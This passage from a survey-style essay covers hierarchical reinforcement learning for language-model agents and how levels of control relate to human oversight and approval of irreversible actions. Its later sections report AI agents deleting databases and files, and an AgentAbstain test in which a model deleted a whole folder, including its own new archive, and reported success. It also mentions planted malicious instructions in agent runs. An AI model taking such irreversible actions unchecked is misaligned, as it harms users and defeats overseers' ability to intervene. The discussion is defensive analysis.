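where q is 1 for a switch and 0 for a keep, β is the probability the model gave to switching, V_new is the estimated value of choosing a new subgoal, and V_old is the estimated value of continuing with the old one. Suppose β is 0.3, V_new is 0.6 and V_old is 0.5. A switch gets credit of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and a keep gets −0.3 × 0.1 = −0.03. Either result makes switching more likely next time, because a new subgoal looks better. The comparison is the same as in the interruption theorem, but with learned estimates.

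Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, HiPER succeeded in 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks. The best earlier method, GiGPO, which has no subgoals, reached 90.8% and 75.2%. HiPER's advantage was especially large in ALFWorld tasks that involve finding and placing two objects, where it succeeded in 95.5% of tasks and GiGPO in 79.2%.

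Part of the improvement came from the output format. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO's success rate in ALFWorld rose from 86.7% to 91.1% when the model also had to write subgoals and switching decisions. HiPER reached 95.3%, so the format and the separate credit each account for about half of its gain over the original GiGPO. The format also helped PPO, a standard training method, but not GRPO, which gives every token in an attempt the same credit. Before any training, the format lowered the model's success rate from 8.3% to 2.9%.

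HiPER switched subgoals increasingly often early in its ALFWorld training, then settled into keeping each one for several turns. Peng and colleagues conclude that it did not collapse into switching at every turn.

### Subgoals that last one turn

An agent's design can include subgoals or skills without making them last more than one step. In *Skill-Pro* (2026), the agent selects a skill before every action, so a skill lasts longer than one step only if the agent keeps choosing it. HiPER lets the agent keep a subgoal but doesn't require it to.

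In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained HiPER with Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, and found that its subgoals rarely lasted. By the end of training, on 55% of turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop, HiPER replaced a subgoal that had lasted only one turn. The average subgoal in ALFWorld lasted 1.7 turns. HiPER sometimes made the opposite mistake and kept a subgoal for too long.

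This resembles the way options shrink in the option-critic method. The proposed solution, STAC, trains the agent to avoid switching subgoals after only one turn and to avoid keeping a subgoal that has already lasted eight turns or more. STAC scales the credit for these decisions to a standard range, then subtracts 0.1. For example, if a switch after one turn had a scaled credit of 0.05, its credit becomes −0.05, and the agent becomes less likely to repeat it. The task reward and the credit for subgoals and actions stay the same.

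STAC reduced one-turn replacements to 7% of turns in ALFWorld and 15% in WebShop. Its subgoals lasted an average of 4.02 turns in ALFWorld and 2.91 in WebShop. The agent could still replan quickly when necessary, and 27% of its subgoals in ALFWorld and 36% in WebShop lasted only one turn. It also held on to old subgoals less often than HiPER did.

Success rates also rose. The table gives the percentage of tasks each method completed, using the checkpoint (saved version) that did best in validation. GRPO and GiGPO are the flat methods.

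| Model | Benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO | HiPER | STAC | STAC's gain over HiPER (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | ALFWorld | 37.5 | 59.1 | 83.3 | 91.4 | 8.1 (0.2 to 16.0) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | WebShop | 44.7 | 51.3 | 61.4 | 69.3 | 7.9 (0.7 to 15.1) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ALFWorld | 7.8 | 12.5 | 28.6 | 52.1 | 23.5 (10.4 to 36.6) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | WebShop | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 17.6 | 15.8 (6.3 to 25.4) |

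The intervals are wide because each figure comes from only three training runs. At the end of training, STAC's advantage with Qwen3-0.6B in ALFWorld was 7.8 points, with an interval that just included zero (−0.3 to 15.9). With the Llama model in WebShop, every other method finished at zero, so that test gives little basis for comparing those methods with one another.

Tasks with two objects are the clearest example of why longer subgoals might help, because the agent has to keep one subgoal while it finds and places the first object, then move on to the second. With Qwen3-0.6B, success on these tasks rose from 23.1% to 81.1%, although HiPER's results varied greatly between runs.

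Longer subgoals explain only part of the advantage over flat methods. HiPER's subgoals in ALFWorld were already very short, yet it beat GiGPO by 24 points. This fits Liu and Jing's finding that options can help even when they last only one step. By the end of one HiPER run, only 1.6% of outputs were in a valid format, so most of the switching decisions were unreadable, but the success rate was still 81.2%. An agent with a planner and an executor therefore may not act on two time scales, even if its success rate is high.

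The results don't contradict those of Peng and colleagues, who used larger models. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues tested nothing larger than the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the original study, and with that model STAC's gain in ALFWorld was only 3.9 points. They also turned off two penalties that HiPER's code can apply to "keep" decisions, and did not test whether tuning those penalties would work as well as STAC.

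### Who chose two and eight turns?

The researchers set both limits in advance. The lower limit was two turns because an agent that replaced every subgoal after one turn would act just like an agent without subgoals. For the upper limit, they divided the 50 turns allowed in an episode by the average number of subgoals in solved tasks. This gave 8.9 turns for ALFWorld and 10.8 for WebShop, and they used eight for both. If the benchmark allowed 100 turns and the tasks stayed the same, the result for ALFWorld would be almost 18.

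The result of the same calculation varies by household task, from 5.9 turns for tasks with two objects to 14.3 for examining an object under a lamp. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues describe the limits as heuristics and did not test other values.

The researchers varied the penalty in ALFWorld. The success rate was 83.3% without it, peaked at 91.4% with a penalty of 0.1, and fell to 87.5% at 0.4, although one-turn replacements kept becoming rarer. Harb and colleagues had found a similar pattern with deliberation cost in Atari games. The researchers chose 0.1 based on these ALFWorld results, so the peak score is somewhat optimistic. They then used the same value for WebShop and Llama.

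Most of the gain came from penalizing early switches. That penalty alone raised success in ALFWorld to 89.2%, while the penalty for keeping old subgoals raised it only to 84.1%. These differences are uncertain because each version had only three runs, but the effects on switching behaviour were clear.

Switching subgoals in STAC takes little or no extra computation, because the model writes out a subgoal on every turn, even when it keeps the previous one. STAC's penalty therefore does not measure computing time. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) trains agents for which planning does take extra computation to replan only when the expected improvement outweighs both the added computation and the instability caused by replanning too often.

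### Skills written as code

A designer can write an agent's longer actions as programs that run until they finish. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) tested this in the dungeon game NetHack in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*. They wrote a library of 78 skills, including exploring, fighting and picking up armour. Each skill is a Python procedure that can issue many game commands and respond to what happens along the way.

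Cupiał and colleagues define these skills as options. A skill can start at any time and ends when its task is complete or something unexpected happens, such as the character losing health. The language model is the policy over options and selects another skill only when the current one ends. NetHack hides much of the dungeon, so a skill's behaviour depends on the history of the game instead of the full state.

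The study compared three sets of actions: individual game commands, skills, and both together. All three versions used the same software for tracking the map and inventory. Fourteen language models played without any training on the game, with these average results:

| | Commands only | Commands and skills | Skills only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress through the game | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
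| Tokens per game | 6.72 million | 3.54 million | 1.74 million |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

Skills nearly tripled progress and cut calls to the language model to about a fifth, because ordinary code handled the steps between calls. The average cost fell by 86%, but a few expensive models probably strongly affected that figure. Token use, which varied less between models, fell by 74%. Even with skills, the agents were very far from finishing the game.

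In MiniHack, a set of smaller tasks built on the same game, skills raised GPT-5's success rate by an average of 55 percentage points. On a task that requires finding a wand and using it in combat, the rate rose from 28% to 97%. On the hardest task, it rose from 0% to 25%.

Access to individual commands helped when the library lacked the right skill. In one game, a guard in a vault demanded that the character drop its gold, and no skill could do this. After several failed attempts with skills, GPT-5 used commands to drop the gold and walk out, then returned to the exploring skill. When the researchers removed whole groups of skills, performance generally fell less for agents with both skills and commands than for those with skills alone. But with the full library, having both more than doubled the average cost, partly because the agent needed more calls to the language model.

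Cupiał and colleagues also trained two small models by reinforcement learning. Their average gain in dungeon level was 7.2 times as large with skills as with commands alone, and 8.6 times as large with both. Every agent made 16 decisions in each stretch of training play, but a single skill could cover many game commands. The agents with skills therefore saw more of the game for the same number of decisions, which probably explains some of their advantage. They also learned faster in real time, so the advantage doesn't depend only on how the researchers counted steps.

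Training the models first on games played by a larger model further raised their final average progress with skills, from 3.45% to 4.46% for one model and from 4.36% to 5.25% for the other.

These skills last because the language model cannot revise its choice while the code is running, whereas in HiPER it can do so on every turn. The drawback is that someone has to write the skills and decide when each one should stop.

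### Options that language models suggest

Language models can suggest useful intermediate goals for an agent, as in AgentOWL, a system by Piriyakulkij and colleagues. AgentOWL also learns a model that predicts which goals it will have achieved when an option ends and leaves out most other details of the game. The agent can then practise combinations of options in this model before trying them in the game. At first it acts on what it learned in the model, then it gradually relies more on a policy trained in the real game, in case the model is wrong.

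New options make learning harder for the options that call them, just as an improving worker in HIRO changes the environment for its manager. AgentOWL therefore excludes training episodes that involve a lower-level option that has had little practice and often fails. An option ends when it reaches its goal or runs out of time, so how long it runs depends largely on the goals people supplied.

In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Qin and colleagues (2026) give the language model a smaller role. Their system explores until one of a set of yes-or-no facts changes, such as whether the agent has coffee or has delivered it. It then learns an option for producing that change, and the language model labels the option. For example, if the agent had coffee before the change and has delivered it afterwards, the label is "act(coffee,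 office)".

The system stores options that succeed often enough and uses their labels to find them in similar tasks. The researchers report faster learning and better transfer between tasks in a simulated office and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The language model labels the options, but where they end depends on the facts the designer chose to track. If the designer also tracked whether the agent is in the corridor, the same delivery could become two options.

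*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) looks for longer actions in the model's internal activity. A second network learns to represent long stretches of this activity as a small number of controllers. Reinforcement learning then chooses among these controllers instead of individual outputs. In grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, this method learned from rare rewards where ordinary reinforcement learning failed. All of these tasks were hierarchical, so the results don't show whether the method would find useful time scales in tasks that aren't.

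## Whether temporal abstraction separates strategic, tactical and operational control

The methods described so far suggest several rules for dividing an agent's decisions into levels. Operational control could be the actions that last one base time step, tactical control the routines that call those actions, and strategic control whatever sets the goals. The three tests from the driving example (a different clock, an extra subroutine and a different goal) help distinguish features of the agent from features of someone's model of it.

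### A different clock

If operational control is whatever lasts one base time step, then "pull out" is operational in the lorry model with one-second steps. With steps of a twentieth of a second, "pull out" becomes an option of about twenty steps and is no longer operational, although the car moves the same way.

The modeller can also make the basic actions longer. By Theorem 1, a fixed set of options can serve as the actions of an SMDP, and Sutton and colleagues allow the base system to be an SMDP too. A modeller can therefore put "overtake", "follow" and "leave at the exit" at the bottom of the hierarchy, as the basic actions of a new process, and build "drive to the station" out of them. Someone planning a delivery driver's week could repeat the step with whole journeys as the basic actions, so that the model would contain nothing shorter than a journey.

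A model whose basic actions are whole manoeuvres is adequate only for an agent that finishes every manoeuvre it starts. It has no decision point partway through a manoeuvre, so it can't represent a driver's choice to abandon one. This rules out some coarse models for some agents, but the modeller can still choose a shorter time step, which moves the boundary, as already shown. Where the one-step rule puts the boundary therefore depends on the modeller's choice of basic actions.

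Measuring duration in seconds instead of steps removes the dependence on the clock. Somebody then has to choose how many seconds separate one level from the next, and even a good choice may put the levels in the wrong order. Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, in *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, give typical durations for four levels of driving:

| Level | What the driver does | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|
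| Targeting | Sets the destination and the criteria for the drive | Minutes |
| Monitoring | Keeps track of the car, traffic and hazards | Ten minutes to the whole journey |
| Regulating | Sets the target speed and position in traffic | One second to one minute |
| Tracking | Keeps to that speed and position | Less than a second |

The strategic level takes less time than the tactical level, because a driver can choose a destination in a few minutes but has to watch the road all the way there.

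### An extra subroutine

Any rule that separates strategic, tactical and operational control by counting levels fails when a programmer adds a layer that doesn't change the agent's behavior. *Learning Abstract Options* (2018) describes a hierarchy with any number of levels, in which each level above the primitive actions has its own termination condition. Suppose an agent has three levels, and a programmer adds a fourth between the top and the middle. Each option in the new layer always selects one particular existing option and ends when that option ends. The agent issues the same commands at the same moments as before, but an option below the new layer, such as "overtake", is now one level further from the top. The programmer could add more layers in the same way.

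Sutton and colleagues point out that every policy over options determines a flat policy, which selects primitive actions directly. The flat policy reproduces the same behaviour without any levels, so if one counts only the layers that make a difference to behaviour, there are none to count.

The flat policy needs a memory, because a driver alongside the lorry may accelerate or drop back depending on an earlier choice. An observer who saw both responses in the same state could infer that the driver was carrying some commitment forward. The driver would have this commitment even without a hierarchy, but the observer could not tell whether it came from one layer or four, or whether it was tactical.

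### A different goal

Feudal methods provide a way to divide levels by which component sets goals for which. This division can stay the same when the time step changes, as it did when Vezhnevets and colleagues moved FuN to a shorter one. But it only ranks the components. In Dayan and Hinton's maze, a manager in the middle of the hierarchy is also a worker for the manager above it, so knowing that it sets goals does not show whether its decisions are strategic or tactical.

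The highest-level decision an agent makes also depends on what someone has asked it to do. A taxi driver told to go to the airport chooses the route. If the passenger insists on a particular route, the driver's highest remaining choice may be which lane to use, even though the car and the roads are the same. The boundary could still be absolute for each goal, but nobody could find it by studying the driver without knowing what the passenger had decided.

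### When the interface is fixed

People who build agents rarely have this much freedom. A car has a steering wheel and pedals, and a software agent has a list of commands that other systems will accept. *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes primitive actions as the fundamental units of interaction between an agent and its environment. On this view, re-basing changes the mathematical description but leaves the agent's real interface unchanged.

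Some boundaries between levels of control are determined once the interface, the time step and the time needed to decide are set. If an agent cannot stop or alter a command after sending it, it has no decisions to make below the level of that command. Above that level, the time needed to decide determines how long the agent should commit to a course of action. In the landmark task, checking at every step whether to interrupt was better than never interrupting only if each check took less than about 0.27 of a step. Engineers who agreed on the paths, the time step and the time per check would get the same figure.

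A wide gap in time scales is also robust to changes in the agent's behaviour. In the example with two buildings, the slower time constant was about 53 times the faster one, whatever the base time step. If the agent changed buildings 50% more often, the ratio would still be about 36, and only an unusual threshold would fail to separate two levels. The same proportional change would reduce the other version's ratio from a little over two to about 1.7, where the number of levels depends on the threshold chosen.

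This reply explains why hierarchies are useful in practice even though a modeller could always have drawn them differently. But the criterion it defends is relative, because the boundaries are exact only after somebody has fixed the interface and the costs. In software, people often change the interface. A firm might give its agent a command line one month and a single "retire service" command the next. Whoever wrote the new command would then have made many of the choices that the agent used to make.

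The reply also provides a boundary only where there is a gap between time scales. In the durations that Hollnagel and colleagues give, tracking ends and regulating begins at one second, so no gap separates them. The only gap between these levels is from one minute to ten, and setting a destination takes "minutes", which probably falls inside it. These figures are too rough to settle how many time scales driving has, but they don't support the claim that it has three.

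### An agent told to cut cloud costs

Suppose a firm tells an agent to reduce the firm's cloud computing bill. The agent chooses which services to retire, plans how to move their data to cheaper storage and runs the necessary commands. These three steps sound like strategic, tactical and operational control, in that order.

Two of the commands are harder to assign to a level. One copies an archive to cheaper storage and takes six hours. The other permanently deletes the original disk in one second, so any records missing from the copy are lost.

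In the agent's task graph, "cut costs" calls "retire service", which calls "migrate data" and "delete disk". "Migrate data" calls "copy archive". The firm also lets the agent spend up to $500 without asking. The copy incurs a transfer charge of $900, so it needs a manager's approval, while the deletion is free and the agent's account already permits it. Four plausible criteria then rank the commands as follows:

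| Criterion | File copy | Deletion | Higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Six hours | One second | Copy |
| Call depth | Three calls below the top | Two calls below the top | Deletion |
| Authority | A manager must approve it | The agent may do it alone | Copy |
| Reach of consequences | A charge of $900 | Possible permanent loss of records | Deletion |

Some of these rankings are easy to change without affecting what happens to the records. If a programmer puts the deletion inside a "clean up" subroutine, the two commands have the same call depth, and a second wrapper puts the deletion below the copy. If the firm raises the spending limit to $1,000, the agent may run either command on its own authority.

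The reach of a mistake can be written in the terms of the decision model:

loss = V(s) − Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the value of the best choice in state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then acting as well as possible. Suppose rewards are in dollars and later rewards count in full. Making an unnecessary copy costs $900. Deleting the disk after an incomplete copy might lose records that cost $200,000 to rebuild. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an early irreversible action can limit the corrections available later, so its cost includes its later consequences. Q(s, a) already includes those later costs.

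This loss stays the same when the modeller adjusts the clock correctly or adds a subroutine. A coarse model might include the deletion in "retire service", but the disk would still disappear at the same moment. Consequences are therefore the criterion, of the four, that changes least when the description changes. They still depend on the goal, because a firm legally required to destroy the records would want the deletion to be permanent. They also depend on facts outside the agent, such as whether another backup exists.

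A decision can have large consequences without being strategic. A driver's half-second steering error can kill someone, while the choice between two equally quick routes may hardly matter. Ranking decisions by their consequences would put the steering error above the choice of route. That may be sensible for a safety engineer, but it isn't what Michon meant by the levels.

AI agents have reportedly caused large consequences with actions that took very little time. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* covers an allegation that the coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. In either case, a person watching the screen would have had little chance to intervene.

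An agent may also have good reason to confirm an action that it has permission to take. In one test in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions began with archiving a single file and ended with permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the whole sequence without asking for confirmation, deleted the archive it had just made and reported success. The instructions authorised the deletion, but the sudden change in scope was a strong reason to check whether the user meant it.

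### Dividing levels by listing functions

SAE International avoids most of these conflicts by listing the functions at each level. Steering is listed as operational, however long a bend lasts and whichever subroutine turns the wheel. The list has been influential. *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), an entry in the EU-funded glossary Taxonomy for Connected Cooperative and Automated Mobility, presents SAE's definition of the dynamic driving task as the "current consensus" and lists the same six subtasks under the same labels.

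SAE International also classifies automation features by whether they cover one manoeuvre, part of a trip or a complete trip. This classification is separate from the levels of control. A feature that overtakes on a motorway without supervision covers only one manoeuvre, but it performs both tactical and operational functions while it is running.

A list of functions works well for driving because cars have similar controls and drivers have similar jobs. The driving list gives no guidance about other activities, and two of its six entries have two labels. The firm could write a list for its cloud agent, with "choose services" as strategic, "plan the migration" as tactical and "run commands" as operational. The deletion would be operational, and a manager who reviewed only the other two levels would never see it. Adding "delete production data" to the strategic list would solve the problem,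 but somebody would first have to notice that deletion was important.

### Control on several levels at once

The discussion so far has assigned each decision to one level. Hollnagel and colleagues object to a related assumption in hierarchical models of driving, that only one level is in control at a time. They take this to be implied by Michon's requirement that a model should enable "control to switch from one level to the other". But a driver may keep the car in its lane, overtake, and monitor the fuel and expected arrival time during the same few seconds.

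Their alternative has four control loops that run simultaneously, one for each level in their table. Each loop supplies goals to the loops below, and feedback usually travels upwards. A new arrival time can therefore lead to riskier manoeuvres, and an automatic safety system that takes control of the car can disturb the driver's regulation of speed and position. Control is effective only if the driver and car together are in control on every level at once. The model is qualitative, so it doesn't predict how large these effects are.

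The criticism applies to an agent that runs every option to its end, because the policy over options has no influence while an option is running. It applies less to MAXQ, where the agent checks every unfinished subtask after each primitive action. Part of the disagreement may also come from the choice of time step. In Salvucci's driving model, steering and monitoring take turns on one processor, so they appear sequential at a fine time step and simultaneous at a coarse one.

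The criticism is serious for long actions, however time is measured. An agent that only waits six hours for its copy command to finish will not notice that a colleague has started using the old service again. It needs something that monitors the higher-level goal while the lower-level command runs.

Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, make a similar demand of the people who oversee machines. They use the idea of meaningful human control, which comes from political debates about autonomous weapons, and say that it should ideally cover strategic, tactical and operational control. They adopt two conditions from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven:

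- **Tracking.** The system always responds to the relevant human reasons for acting or refraining from acting.
- **Tracing.** At least one person understands what the system can really do and accepts moral responsibility for its behaviour.

In the cloud case, a manager may know that the firm must keep certain records for seven years. That requirement bears on the deletion, but approving a list of services to retire does not convey it to the agent. Tracking fails if the agent deletes the disk despite the requirement, and tracing fails if no one responsible for the agent knows that its account can delete disks.

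This requirement does not depend on an absolute boundary between strategic, tactical and operational control. Human reasons must influence every decision to which they are relevant, and redrawing the task graph does not change which decisions those are.

Automating the lower levels may make the remaining human work harder. Heikoop and colleagues counted the kinds of behaviour that various driving tasks require of a newly licensed driver. Partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed under supervision, reduced the skills required from 128 to 114 but raised the behaviours required for unfamiliar situations from 65 to 81. The counts come from training documents and some inference, and they weight every item equally, so the direction of each change is more informative than its size.

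### Approval at the ends of options

A firm that wants human control over an agent has to decide when the agent should stop and ask for approval. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to follow and correct an agent at the level of options. "Reach the stairs" is easier to judge than a list of forces on a robot's joints. The switch from one option to the next is therefore a convenient time to ask.

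Suppose the cloud job takes 40 turns, and the agent keeps each subgoal for four turns, close to the average for STAC in ALFWorld. If a manager approves every subgoal before the agent starts it, the job needs ten approvals instead of 40. At HiPER's average of 1.7 turns per subgoal, it would need about 24. A training penalty that researchers chose to improve success rates could therefore also change how often the agent consults a person.

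The fifth segment runs from turn 17 to turn 20, and its subgoal is "move the archive to cheaper storage". The agent copies the files on turn 17, checks them on turn 18, deletes the original disk on turn 19 and writes a report on turn 20. The manager approves the subgoal before turn 17 and cannot intervene again until turn 21. If the check on turn 18 missed a damaged file, the manager learns of it only after the original is gone. The subgoal is also ambiguous, since "move" could be a request to delete the original or a loose way of saying "copy".

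Even if the manager also sees the exact command for the first turn of each segment, 30 of the 40 turns go unreviewed. A deletion equally likely on any turn would have a 75% chance of going unreviewed. Halving the segments to two turns would double the approvals to 20 and still leave a 50% chance. Requiring approval for every turn might not be enough, because a single turn can start a script that deletes thousands of files.

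### Checks triggered by consequences

The agent can instead stop whenever its next command could do lasting damage. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a system that checks some of an agent's proposed actions before they run. Most go through unchecked. JevAct checks those that would change data or end the agent's attempt, either by transferring the user to a person or by telling the user that nothing more is possible. If a proposal fails the check, JevAct discards it and asks the model for another, up to a fixed number of revisions.

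A language model prepares these automatic checks in advance by turning the organization's policy into yes-or-no questions and rules for combining the answers. A firm could use the same trigger to call a manager.

Whether an action changes data is a crude sign of its danger, since many changes are easy to reverse. *POLAR* (2026) gives each action a reversibility score instead of a yes-or-no label, and works out the steps for undoing it before anyone approves it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes, from R0 to R4. Reading is R0. After an R1 action, the agent can restore the earlier state exactly. After an R2 action, it can restore that state except for a limited difference that the user accepts. R4 includes disclosure to outsiders and any command the system does not recognize. By default, the system asks for approval at R2 and above.

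An earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, the agent already has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. With a complete backup that the agent can restore, deleting the disk could be R1 and need no approval under the default rule. Without such a backup, the agent should stop before running the same one-second command.

The options framework can include this kind of check. The designer sets the termination probability to 1 whenever the option's next command would be irreversible, so the option ends before the command runs. In the 40-turn job, the segment that began on turn 17 would end after turn 18, and the deletion would start a new segment on turn 19. The manager would have 11 approval points, including one immediately before the deletion. The designer still has to judge which commands are irreversible.

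Waghmare and Sufi tested their approach on recordings of 2,158 agent runs. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, the system would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 8,761 tool calls, or about once every 4.6 calls. This is similar in frequency to asking at the end of every four-turn segment, although the stops come at different points and a turn can contain more than one call.

The other runs contained malicious instructions planted for the agent to find. In 29 of them, the attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. Their system would have stopped before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing. It would have caught the other 11 because it treated fetching a web page as a possible way to leak data. In ordinary runs, the simpler rule would have led to almost as many questions, 1,895.

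These results show where the checks would have occurred, but not how much harm they would have prevented. The researchers did not rerun the agents, so nobody knows what the agents would have done after a refusal or whether a person would have noticed the attack. All the recordings also came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Judging consequences is difficult. One of the researchers rated 148 tools with help from an AI system. Only 75 ratings matched the project's draft classifications, and most of the rest were higher than the draft. The disagreements included whether to count possible observation by outsiders and who had to be able to carry out the recovery. In a separate test, restoring a saved file undid the agent's edit but also erased someone else's later work.

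Saving a copy before each change can reduce interruptions, but it can also remove useful ones. In the recordings, simulated backups eliminated 15 approval points, 14 of them in runs with planted instructions. All 15 files could be restored exactly, but a manager might still have wanted to know why the agent was changing them.
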